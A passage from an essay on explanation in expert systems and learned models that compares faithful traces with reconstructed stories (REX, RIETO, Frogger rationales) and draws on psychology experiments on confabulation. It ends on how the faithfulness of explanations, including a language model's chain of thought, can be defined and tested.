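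Most of the other requirements on the list concern conversation. Explanations should follow normal patterns of discourse, take the user's knowledge and earlier questions into account, and offer an alternative when the first attempt fails. *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems* (Swartout and Moore, 1993) gives a shorter list of five requirements: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency (enough knowledge in the system to answer users' questions), low construction overhead and efficiency. Fidelity remains as important as before. The last two requirements are new and concern the developer's effort and the program's speed.

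The rule about sources deals well with text that falls out of date, but it does not guarantee accuracy, although Paris writes that it does because the explanations always come from the underlying knowledge. The garage's program consulted the owner's case record, which included the remark about the smell of petrol. A planner could have taken that remark from the record and offered it as a ground for the verdict, and the explanation would have misreported the reasoning despite coming from the right source. Accuracy also depends on which items the planner selects, and the condition about goals in the design history does more to ensure accuracy than the rule about sources.

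Swartout, who held this view, did not require every explanation to be literally accurate. He points out that good teachers tell white lies, simplifying a subject until the account is wrong but easier to build on. In his example, the old Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage once potassium fell below a threshold, while the newest version varied the cut with how low the potassium was. A teacher might well describe the threshold first. XPLAIN could not do this, and Swartout proposed that it keep its old versions to use as simplifications, then explain how things really worked. The reader would have a false picture of the program until that second explanation, so the proposal does not fit easily with the 1991 rule.

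### The extra work for developers

One objection is that this approach takes too much work. A developer who wants a program that recommends doses must also write down the causal facts, general principles and definitions, and needs an automatic programmer that can combine them. Swartout first planned to create the design records by hand because he expected the automatic programmer to be too hard to build. He changed his mind when he found that, once the knowledge was explicit enough to support explanations based on an understanding of the program, having the machine write the code was not much more difficult. He suspected that this was generally true, in which case there would be no easier way to get such explanations.

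Swartout also considered the alternative of working backward from an existing program to its reasons. A program that did this would need much the same facts and principles, and would also have to guess which of several possible reasons lay behind a piece of code.

He also replies that the knowledge can be reused. When he extended XPLAIN from anticipating poisoning to detecting it, he did not have to change the Writer's algorithm and could keep much of the domain model. Moore and Paris also report that they could reuse many of their explanation strategies in systems for a space station, computer networks and a cardiac intensive care unit. Paris adds that maintenance becomes easier, because a developer changes a fact in one place and the program writer derives the new system.

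These replies are reasonable, but the evidence for them is limited. XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the Digitalis Advisor. The missing parts included the routines for judging whether the patient was improving, although Swartout expected no major conceptual difficulty with them. Paris describes the systems her group built as "demonstration-size". Neither Swartout nor Paris compares development time with that for an ordinary rule-based system of the same scope, although the objection depends on that comparison.

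### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) makes a related case about learned models, which derive their rules from data instead of from experts. Developers often leave such a model opaque and use a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that the second model cannot agree with the first everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the first. Wherever they disagree, the explanation is wrong about the first model. For serious decisions, she therefore wants models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a table of points.

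The main objection is that a readable model will predict less accurately. Rudin denies that this is generally true. When the data consist of meaningful items, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, she holds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and that a readable model makes errors in the data easier to spot. Her reply is weaker for images and ordinary language, where a single pixel or letter means little. Any loss of accuracy should therefore be measured for each task, because a readable model that does well on court records may not do well on X-rays.

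A readable model meets the demand for fidelity because the explanation is the model itself, but it does not meet Swartout's demand for justification. A rule learned from past cases may state exactly which patients should get a smaller dose but not why, so the doctor lacks a reason, as she did with MYCIN's tetracycline rule. To supply the reason, somebody would still have to write the equivalent of a domain model and show that the learned rule follows from it.

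## The view that an explanation is a separately constructed story

Somebody has to write down the reasons that a program's rules leave out, but Wick and Thompson, unlike Swartout and Moore, do not require the program that solves the problem to use them. Wick and Thompson observe that a detailed trace suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They leave the problem solver as it is and add a second program, with its own knowledge of the subject, to work out how to lead the user to the answer.

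### Two routes to the same answer

Wick and Thompson wrote *The Line of Reasoning versus the Line of Explanation* (1988) with Cécile Paris, who later helped write the fidelity requirement. So people in both camps accepted that an explanation may take a different route from the computation. They disagreed about where the explanation's material may come from.

A conventional explanation program has access to the full trace of the expert system's reasoning. It may leave out steps and add background, but as Wick describes it, everything it prints is based on the line of reasoning. A reconstructive program starts from only some elements of the reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them. Decoupling is the degree to which the line of explanation can depart from the line of reasoning. It ranges from none, where the explanation is the trace, to complete, where the explanation program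 never consults the trace.

Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, set out the general model, and their program REX (for "reconstructive explanation") put it to work. Two later accounts describe its operation, one in the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and one by Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*. Together they give roughly this procedure:

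1. The expert system finishes its work, and REX takes key elements from the trace, including the data and the conclusion.
2. REX matches these elements to a textbook account of the subject. This account relates cues (things one can observe), hypotheses (possible answers) and goals (what one is trying to find out).
3. It looks for a causal chain in the textbook account that leads from the data to the conclusion.
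4. It puts the chain into English.

In Wick and Thompson's example, water under a concrete dam is pushing it upward too strongly, and the expert system has concluded that the soil beneath is eroding. REX's textbook knowledge includes damaged drainage pipes as a sign of such erosion. An engineer can readily see why, since soil washing out from under a dam can break the pipes, and broken pipes no longer carry off the water that pushes the dam up. The explanation would be just as good if the expert system had never considered the pipes and had reached its conclusion by eliminating every other cause.

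REX does not have to ignore the trace to that extent. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, note that it allows different degrees of coupling for different audiences. An invented version for the garage shows what changes with the setting:

| What the second program receives | A story it could build |
|---|---|
| The facts, the rules and the verdict | Coughing points to the fuel supply, and in a car over eight years old that means a clogged filter. |
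| The facts the rules used, and the verdict | In eleven years a filter collects a lot of dirt. It then starves the engine, which coughs. |
| The case record and the verdict | The engine coughs and the car smells of petrol, so the fuel supply is in trouble, and the trouble is a clogged filter. |

The story in the middle row contains none of the rules that the program applied, but it still shows the owner which facts about her car mattered. The story in the bottom row is wrong even about which facts mattered. A builder can therefore leave a good deal of freedom in how the story connects the facts but strictly fix which facts it may use.

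Some contemporaries thought Wick and Thompson went too far. Wick and Thompson's second program had to be able to solve the original problem itself, which Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, did not want to require. They did not object to an artificial tree of reasons that differed in places from the system's reasoning, but they thought it should give the user at least a feeling for the structure of the problem and the kind of search the system had made. None of the stories in the table does this, because none shows that the program worked backward from the filter.

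### Why anyone would set the trace aside

A computation has to be fast, and the quickest way to find an answer is often a poor way to check it. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97. It may have tried dividing by each prime number in turn, failing 22 times before it reached 83, or it may have used the fact that 8,051 is 90² − 7². Someone who doubts the answer can multiply 83 by 97 without knowing which method the program used.

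Kühn and Birk likewise argue that the developer of an expert system wants to know how it derived its solution, which only a trace can show. The end user mostly wants to know why the solution is adequate. For that purpose, they argue, it may be best to disregard the trace completely, because its contents are suited to the machine.

This also lets the people who build the problem solver choose whichever method gives the best answers. Davis could not imagine what a program that diagnosed by Bayes' theorem would usefully print halfway through. On Wick's view, it would not have to print anything. He wrote in 1994 that if a system's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the explanation could use a more understandable approach instead.

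The argument that matters most for trust is that a second route can reveal mistakes. Wick compares this to explaining a problem at work to someone else and noticing something you had missed. He suggests that the system could become much more confident in a hypothesis if several methods support it. And if a program has learned some of its rules from experience, trying to justify them might reveal exceptions that it missed during learning.

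The car whose month-old filter the garage's program still diagnoses as clogged is a case of this kind. A second program with textbook knowledge would try to explain the diagnosis by years of accumulated dirt. If the case record included the filter's replacement, the second program would find only one month of dirt and could not link it to a clogged filter. A trace of the garage's program would have shown two rules that applied correctly.

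Wick went further and proposed that the expert system change its strategy when an explanation uncovers something new. This would recouple the two programs he had argued for decoupling. The explanation would become part of the reasoning, so a record of how the system reached its final answer would have to include it.

### RIETO and the lathe

Kühn and Birk, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, built RIETO, the purest example of this view. RIETO explains plans for a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal while a tool cuts it to shape. A plan specifies how to hold the piece, which cuts to make in which order, and the tool, speed, feed and depth for each cut.

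RIETO builds its explanations from the job description, the finished plan, the user's question and a knowledge base it shares with the planning program, without using the trace. The builders had collected the knowledge from textbooks, earlier cases and experts. They linked each formal rule to the ordinary text it came from, to its source and, where they had one, to a reason. For example, the recommendation to limit cutting speed for rough cuts in cast iron is linked to the reason that the tool would otherwise wear quickly, whereas MYCIN had no such reason recorded for its tetracycline rule.

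When a user asks why a setting has its value, RIETO looks for a single rule to present, using four criteria in succession:

- **Pertinence:** the rule draws a conclusion about that setting, whatever value it recommends.
- **Adequacy:** its conditions hold for this job.
- **Consistency:** its conclusion agrees with the plan.
- **Specificity:** it fits this job and this plan more closely than the other candidates do.

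In a sample session, the user selects a cutting insert's size, 15, and clicks "Why?". RIETO displays the explanation that cuts with a medium chip section call for a square insert of size 15. The user asks why that recommendation holds, then asks for its source, which is a basic textbook on lathing. RIETO has no "How?" button because it could not produce an answer to that question.

RIETO can also criticise a plan. If every applicable rule supports a value other than the plan's, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the setting and lists those rules. A user can propose another value and ask "Why not?". RIETO then sorts the applicable rules into those that support the plan's value, those that support the user's and those that are compatible with both. If all the arguments support the user's value, it reports that the user's value is better.

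### Does such an explanation deceive the user?

Kühn and Birk put this question to themselves. If the explanation contains knowledge that the system did not use, a user has no guarantee that the system applied it to this job or will apply it to similar jobs. They accept the objection completely where developers are concerned, who need a trace. For end users, they reply with a comparison of three solutions:

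- S<sub>O</sub> is the optimal solution, the one that works best in practice.
- S<sub>P</sub> is the one the problem solver proposed.
- S<sub>E</sub> is the one for which the explanation tool has the most convincing arguments.

They argue that a user is harmed when S<sub>P</sub> or S<sub>E</sub> is far from S<sub>O</sub>. The distance between S<sub>P</sub> and S<sub>E</sub>, which the objection concerns, matters less to her. They add that S<sub>E</sub> is probably better than S<sub>P</sub>, because the problem solver has to ignore some relevant knowledge to finish at all, whereas RIETO can apply all its knowledge to one setting.

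The reply is right that a machinist who needs a good shaft today cares more about the shaft than about how the program reached its settings. But the reply depends on S<sub>E</sub> being close to S<sub>O</sub>, which Kühn and Birk present as a reasonable assumption but do not test. The assumption is open to some doubt because RIETO considers one setting at a time, while the settings of a lathe depend on one another. For example, the best-supported speed and the best-supported depth of cut might together require more power than the machine has. Both programs also use the same knowledge base, so a wrong figure in a textbook would move S<sub>P</sub> and S<sub>E</sub> away from the optimum in the same direction.

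Kühn and Birk also claim that a reconstructive explanation, unlike a trace, has no bias toward the problem solver's answer. But the consistency criterion favours the given solution, as they say themselves. RIETO presents criticism unprompted only when nothing supports the plan. If ten recommendations about cutting speed apply to a job and nine are against the planned speed, a user who clicks "Why?" gets the one that supports it. She sees the others only if she then asks "Why not?" or clicks "Info?", which lists every applicable rule.

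Their reply also leaves out the half of their objection about similar jobs. A machinist who reads that medium chips call for a size 15 insert will expect the program to choose one next time, but it may not if it chose this one for another reason. The owner's neighbour, whose six-year-old car also coughed and smelled of petrol, is in the same position.

Whether this is deceptive depends partly on what the text claims. The recommendation about inserts is a claim about lathes, so its truth does not depend on what the program did. But people who ask why a machine made a choice will usually take the answer as the machine's reason. A line stating that these are arguments for the plan, not a record of how the program made it, would remove most of the misunderstanding, but it would not address the nine missing recommendations.

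### How much a second route is worth

The claim that a second route can expose errors is open to calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert system gets 80% of its answers right, and that a separate program finds a story for 95% of the right answers. The value of a story then depends on how often the program also finds one for a wrong answer. For 1,000 answers:

| | Stories for 90% of wrong answers | Stories for 20% of wrong answers |
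|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a story | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong answers with a story | 180 | 40 |
| **Chance that an answer with a story is right** | **81%** | **95%** |
| Right answers without a story | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers without a story | 20 | 160 |
| **Chance that an answer without a story is right** | **67%** | **20%** |

In the left-hand column, the user learns almost nothing from the story, since she could already be 80% sure before reading it. In the right-hand column, a story is good evidence, and the lack of one is a serious warning. The stories might read equally well in both cases.

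In general, finding a story changes the odds that the answer is right as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with a story ÷ share of wrong answers with a story)

The odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before the program looks for a story. Finding one raises them to about 4.2 to 1 in the left-hand column and 19 to 1 in the right-hand one. The increase depends only on the ratio between how often the program finds stories for right answers and how often it finds them for wrong ones, so a program that often fails to find a story can be more useful than one that rarely fails. If it found stories for half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, an answer with a story would be right about 98% of the time, but half of the right answers would have no explanation.

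Several features of these designs make a wrong answer more likely to get a story. REX starts from the conclusion and searches for a path to it, and a richer textbook account offers more paths, including paths to wrong conclusions. RIETO needs only one applicable rule that supports the plan. An error in the case record or in a shared knowledge base can also cause the same mistake in the problem solver and the explainer. RIETO's check, which Kühn and Birk call an independent verification, is independent of the problem solver's search but not of the knowledge behind it.

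The second route may still be useful, but its usefulness has to be measured. RIETO would be easy to test because it accepts plans from any source, including those written by hand. Someone could give it a hundred plans with planted errors and count how many it justified. Kühn and Birk do not report such a count.

### Stories built while the system reasons

Barzilay and colleagues criticized REX on more practical grounds, because its second program has to redo much of the expert system's work to build its causal chain. They also thought that Swartout and Moore's approach required too much work from developers, who had been slow to adopt it. In 1998 they proposed an intermediate design, in which the explanation has its own model but the expert system fills it in as it reasons.

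They tried it on the Security Assistant, a program that recommends ways to protect a computer system. The program starts from a kind of damage, such as someone altering a database, and looks for a defence that prevents it directly. If it finds none, it works out which attacks could cause the damage, which conditions make those attacks possible, and what would prevent those conditions.

To build the explanation model, a domain expert wrote several explanations by hand, and a "communication engineer" analysed the concepts in them. The resulting model describes the subject more simply than the rules do. For example, the reasoning program represents prevention as a relation among five things: the defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and whatever would negate the defence. The explanation model includes only the defence and the kind of damage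 it prevents.

As the rules run, extra rules copy the results into this model, and a text planner turns the model into prose. In one explanation, the system recommends nondiscretionary security measures (controls that individual users cannot switch off) at a site called Ramstein. These measures prevent illegal local login. Illegal login may enable illegal access, which may enable someone to modify a data file directly and so substitute a false one. The explanation presents these steps in roughly the reverse order of the search, which began with the damage.

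This design makes it much harder to tell a story like the one about the smell of petrol, because the particulars enter the model as the reasoning produces them. Such stories are still possible, since the explanation model may include information that the reasoning never needed, and the extra rules have to stay consistent with the originals. Simplifying can also omit useful information. A system administrator would want to know what could defeat the recommended measures, but the two-part relation leaves that out. Barzilay and colleagues also admit that the model does not lend itself to questions about why the program is asking for something, because they did not intend it to mimic the reasoning.

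Probabilistic systems need a different compromise, since they may have no chain of rules to follow. Around 1990, Max Henrion and Marek Druzdzel proposed explaining them with scenarios. A scenario is one complete way that things could have happened, told as if it were certain. The explanation presents the most probable scenarios in which the conclusion is true alongside the most probable ones in which it is false, with their probabilities.

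An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a garage's model expects the following among 100 cars that cough:

- 50 have a filter clogged by age.
- 10 have a filter clogged by dirty petrol.
- 25 have worn spark plugs.
- 15 have some other fault.

The model therefore gives a clogged filter a probability of 60%. If the owner reads only the likeliest scenario on each side, an old filter and worn plugs, she sees 50 against 25 and may conclude that the probability is 67%. Adding the scenario about dirty petrol would mislead her further, to about 71%, unless the remaining faults were also included.

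These stories take their contents and numbers from the model that produced the answer, so they are faithful to the system's knowledge. They need not match its computation, because a program can compute the 60% without working through the cars one scenario at a time. Unlike RIETO's answer to "Why?", they also show the user the best case against the conclusion without her having to ask.

### Rationales learned from people playing a game

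A later form of the view does not use a written knowledge base. In *Rationalization* (2018), Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues explained the moves of a program that plays Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The program had learned to play by trial and error, so it had no rules to print, only numbers estimating how good each move was.

Ehsan and colleagues had people play the game and say aloud why they made each move. They then trained a neural network, of the kind used to translate between languages, to turn the state of the game and the chosen move into a sentence like those the players had spoken. The resulting "rationalizations" explain a move as if a person had made it. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that the sentences reveal how the program decides. They wanted an explanation that a layperson could understand immediately,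 during the game.

They presented the player as a robot crossing dangerous terrain and compared the result with two alternatives, a robot that only announced its moves and one that displayed its numbers. People found the robot that gave humanlike reasons more satisfying than either. This is a fair test of what people like, but the alternatives were weak. An announcement contains no reason, and the numbers amount to the kind of raw trace that users had been complaining about since MYCIN.

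*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), by much the same group, trained the network to produce two styles of rationale, one about the frog's immediate surroundings and one about the whole screen. Participants rated how much the rationales gave them confidence in the program, seemed human, justified the move and were easy to understand. The generated rationales did better than ones picked at random. Participants tended to prefer the more detailed style, partly because it helped them form a stable picture of how the program behaved.

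That preference is understandable, but the studies measured people's impressions, and viewers can form a stable but wrong picture of how the program works. Suppose the frog waits at the kerb and the network writes that it is letting a truck go by. A viewer will expect it to cross when the road is clear. But the program may have waited because of a quirk in its learned numbers, and it may wait again on an empty road. To find out whether the rationales help, the researchers would have had to ask viewers to predict the frog's next move.

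The learned storyteller also produces a sentence for every move, good or bad, whereas RIETO could report that no rule supported a setting and REX could fail to find a path from the data to the conclusion. In the calculation above, both shares would therefore be 100%, and a user who was 80% sure of an answer would have no reason to become surer just because a story arrived. Any evidence would have to come from checking the sentence's content against the game.

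## Do human experts report their reasoning or reconstruct it?

Defenders of constructed explanations supported their case by pointing out that people also tell stories about their own decisions. Wick wrote that experts cannot recall many details of how they solved a problem. When someone asks for an explanation, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as what the textbooks say, much as REX does. He added that this freedom to go beyond what they remember may be partly why human explanations are so good. Psychologists have tested whether people reconstruct their reasons, which is a separate question from whether doing so makes their explanations better.

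### Asking people for their reasons

The best-known evidence for reconstruction comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 81 psychology students memorised pairs of words, some of which were likely to prompt a particular answer later. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as the reason for an answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

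Some of these reasons may have been right, as Nisbett and Wilson concede. If 20 students in 100 gave the expected answer, about 10 of them would have given it anyway, and for those 10 a mother's choice of detergent could be the real cause.

It is harder to defend the reasons in another of their studies, in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect. (Some may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge.)

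Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they made it. If so, an outsider who knows only the outline of the situation should explain the choice equally well. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings.

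The researchers measured agreement by correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Rating | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence. Most people know what ought to count in judging intelligence, and the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. By that standard, a second program given only the case record and the verdict is an outsider, even when its story happens to be right.

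The low correlations are weak evidence that the readers knew nothing, because each compares averages for only five facts. With five points, a correlation as strong as 0.8, positive or negative, occurs by chance about one time in ten. Critics also objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and their reanalysis of this one found clear evidence that people had some access to their own mental processes.

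### Thinking aloud and remembering later

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out conditions under which people's reports should be reliable. In their model, whatever a person attends to passes through a short-term memory that holds only a few items. The person can report an item while it is there. Some items also reach long-term memory, from which the person can sometimes retrieve them. If something never entered short-term memory, nobody can report it, and a person who has to answer anyway will infer it. The timing and wording of the question therefore matter:

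- **While working:** people who think aloud report what they are attending to. This may slow them slightly but does not change how they solve the problem.
- **Immediately afterwards:** some of the material is still in short-term memory and helps them retrieve the rest.
- **Later, or in general terms:** a question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites them to fill gaps with general knowledge of how one ought to do them.

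The experiments they review mostly support this. In one set of card-sorting experiments, people stated the rule they were following before placing each card, and their placement contradicted the rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials. In another study, people solving block puzzles sometimes reported a sudden insight, but the transcripts of their thinking aloud always contained the steps leading up to it.

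Ericsson and Simon reply that many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were asked too late, could be answered without consulting memory, or concerned things that were never in memory. For example, a student cannot remember why she acted differently from students in another group, because she never compared herself with them.

The two sides also interpret an older experiment differently. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and swung it like a pendulum. Nisbett and Wilson stress that fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described more than one step in reaching the solution mentioned it. The people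 who left it out described the idea as arriving all at once, so they may have had little to remember. But this does not explain another of Maier's results. Some people first saw him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played a part.

Wick cites Ericsson and Simon for his claim about experts. They are the leading defenders of verbal reports, but their model supports him on one point. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so a beginner may be able to report steps that an expert no longer can. Ericsson and Simon compare this change to compiling a computer program, and it typically makes the skill about ten times faster. Clancey doubted that physicians had ever consciously taken the steps missing from MYCIN's rules. Whether the steps became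 automatic or were never conscious, an expert who has to supply them must construct them.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Earlier experiments on reported reasons mostly compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to do so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds, the participant then held the chosen photograph and explained the choice. On 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

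Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when swaps they reported only in the interview afterwards are included. When they missed the swap, they explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons fit only the new face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others fit only the original, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph was solemn. Many were too general to assign to either face.

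Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between those explanations and the rest. Participants were also no more likely to be unable to give a reason after a swap. Having a reason was therefore no evidence that a participant had chosen that face, just as a program's story is little evidence for its answer if the program finds stories for wrong answers almost as often as for right ones.

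One objection is that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled this out. A more serious limitation is that choosing between faces may involve little reasoning to remember. Some participants had only two seconds to look, although most thought that was enough. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps but still missed most of them.

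*Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to investments and pensions. When people missed the swap, 20% of their responses implied a significant change of preference, while 62% kept to the original preference. People may hold on to their reasons better when they had more substantial ones, though these figures do not establish this.

Replying to critics in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. They designed choice blindness to fill that gap, and researchers still use it. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) used it to study how introspection fails without people noticing.

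### Experts and textbooks

None of these participants was an expert explaining a professional judgement. The closest evidence comes from studies that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores and stockbrokers assessed shares. Researchers asked them how much weight they gave each factor, then calculated the weights from their actual judgements. The two sets differed substantially, but almost every study found at least some agreement.

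Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training. A clinician has learned which scores should count, and could probably state her weights before seeing a patient. They expect the same of car mechanics deciding between ignition and carburettor trouble. A reconstructed explanation can therefore be accurate if the expert followed the textbook. But suppose a mechanic blames the fuel filter because the last two cars with the same symptom had clogged ones, then tells the owner about years of accumulated dirt. His explanation omits the two earlier cars, the part of his reasoning the owner would most want to know.

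Wick looked for decoupling directly in a protocol study of people solving and explaining integrals. An invented example shows what it could look like in that subject. The problem is to integrate 2x cos(x²). A practised solver might guess sin(x²), differentiate it and see that it works. When she explains the answer to a student, she might instead substitute u = x², so that du = 2x dx and

∫ 2x cos(x²) dx = ∫ cos u du = sin u + C = sin(x²) + C

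The substitution is valid, and the student can use it on other problems, whereas the guess helps only someone who already has a feel for the answer. The student can also check the result by differentiating it, but a patient usually has no similar way to check a doctor's conclusion.

A transcript of the solver thinking aloud would show the difference, at least if she voiced her guess. To find out whether her later explanation draws on memory at all, researchers would also need a second mathematician to explain the same answer without having seen her work. If her explanation matches her transcript no better than his does, she probably reconstructed hers. The same comparison with doctors or mechanics would do much to settle the factual question, especially if it included cases where they departed from the textbook.

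### Whether programs should copy people

Experts probably reconstruct a good deal of their reasoning, especially when they are well practised and someone asks them about it later. This doesn't show that reconstruction makes their explanations good, because none of the experiments above compared the usefulness of reconstructed and remembered explanations. Researchers could compare them by letting some experts review transcripts of their own thinking before explaining a case, then testing whether their listeners learn more or make better decisions than the other experts' listeners.

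People also have to reconstruct their reasoning because they cannot keep a complete record of their thoughts, whereas a program like the garage's can store every rule it applies. When an accurate account matters enough, people do not rely on their own memories. Airliners, for example, carry flight recorders even though the pilots could often give investigators a plausible account.

Human explanations may be good because speakers select and arrange material for the listener, which they can do without inventing any of it. Paris's text planner could do the same without the gaps in human memory, because it took its material from the program's design record.

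People's reconstructed explanations can also do harm. Suppose an employer rates an applicant lower because he does not expect to meet her, but sincerely blames the coffee she spilled. She will be more careful with coffee at her next interview, but that won't address the actual cause of her lower rating.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

A related dispute is about decisions made by systems whose workings people cannot readily follow. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Zerilli and colleagues review evidence of how opaque human decisions can be, and argue that machines are in some respects little worse than people, or even better.

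In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates this as an argument with two premises: opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from the machines. Hill rejects the argument. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

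The evidence from psychology mainly concerns the first premise, and does not support it for every system. The steps of an expert system with a trace are easier to inspect than those of any person in these experiments, so human forgetfulness does not justify discarding the trace. The comparison with people is more persuasive for a system that has no readable record.

The second premise would be doubtful even if the first were true. We may tolerate poor explanations from people because we cannot get better ones, but that is no reason to accept them from a machine that could easily do better. A single program may also decide thousands of cases, so an undiscovered faulty rule can do more damage than one mechanic's bad habit. But a faithful record can be hard to produce or too long to read, and Zerilli and colleagues are right that comparing a machine with an imaginary, perfectly candid human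 would exaggerate the machine's faults.

How much transparency to demand depends on what the explanation is for, and experiments on memory cannot settle that question. A student learning to integrate loses little if her teacher guessed the answer. A rejected job applicant needs to know what counted against her, whether a person or an expert system made the decision.

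## What makes a story faithful, and how to test it

An employer who tells a rejected applicant what counted against her needs a way to check that the account is right. Careful reading is not enough, because people who explained choices they had never made sounded as certain as anyone else, and the story about the smell of petrol reads at least as well as the trace. Builders of expert systems could compare a story with the program's rules. A learned model usually has no list of rules, so researchers who study these models have had to define faithfulness more carefully and test it indirectly. Their definitions and tests also apply to the garage's program, where it is easy to see what each test detects.

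### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as accuracy about a model's reasoning process. They argue that people who rate explanations by reading them can only measure plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A test should not rely on the correct answers either, since a wrong prediction also needs a faithful explanation. They also want tests for models that people can supposedly read directly, the kind Rudin recommends, to check that what people read there is how the model decides.

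An explanation can help its users and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. Similarly, a storyteller that finds stories mostly for right answers helps users decide which answers to trust, even if the stories are unfaithful.

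The definition does not settle what a reasoning process is, or when two programs share one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on three assumptions, which they list without defending:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

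The two ways of factoring 8,051 contradict the first assumption because they give the same answer by different methods. The garage's rules contradict the last assumption because the car's age matters only if the engine coughs.

Researchers had mostly used such tests to show that particular methods were not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. An explanation only approximates the model, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For example, "an old car that coughs has a clogged filter" reliably describes the garage's program for fifteen-year-old cars but not for cars of about eight. They left it to others to turn this proposal into a measure.

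### Text that describes a decision and text that helps to make it

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires only that the explanation reflect how the model decided. Causal faithfulness also requires that the decision depend on the text of the explanation, which is possible only if the system produces that text before deciding.

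REX and RIETO print their explanations after the answer, so those explanations cannot be causally faithful in this sense. MYCIN's trace cannot be either. MYCIN's conclusion depends on the steps that the trace records, but deleting the record just before MYCIN printed its conclusion would not change the conclusion. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, can be causally faithful because the model can use it to produce the answer.

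A decision can depend on a text that describes it inaccurately. Suppose the garage splits its program in two. The first half writes a note, "coughing and a smell of petrol, so a fuel fault", and the second half searches the note for "fuel fault" before it checks the car's age. Erasing the note removes the verdict, so the verdict depends on the note. But the first half wrote "fuel fault" because of the coughing alone, so the note is wrong about the smell, just as the original story was. Erasing the text therefore shows whether the program used it, but a tester has to check separately whether the text is true.

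### Removing the cited facts, or keeping only those

One family of tests takes an explanation as a list of the facts that mattered. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures of this kind, which Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, describes. Both start from the model's confidence in its answer when it has all the facts:

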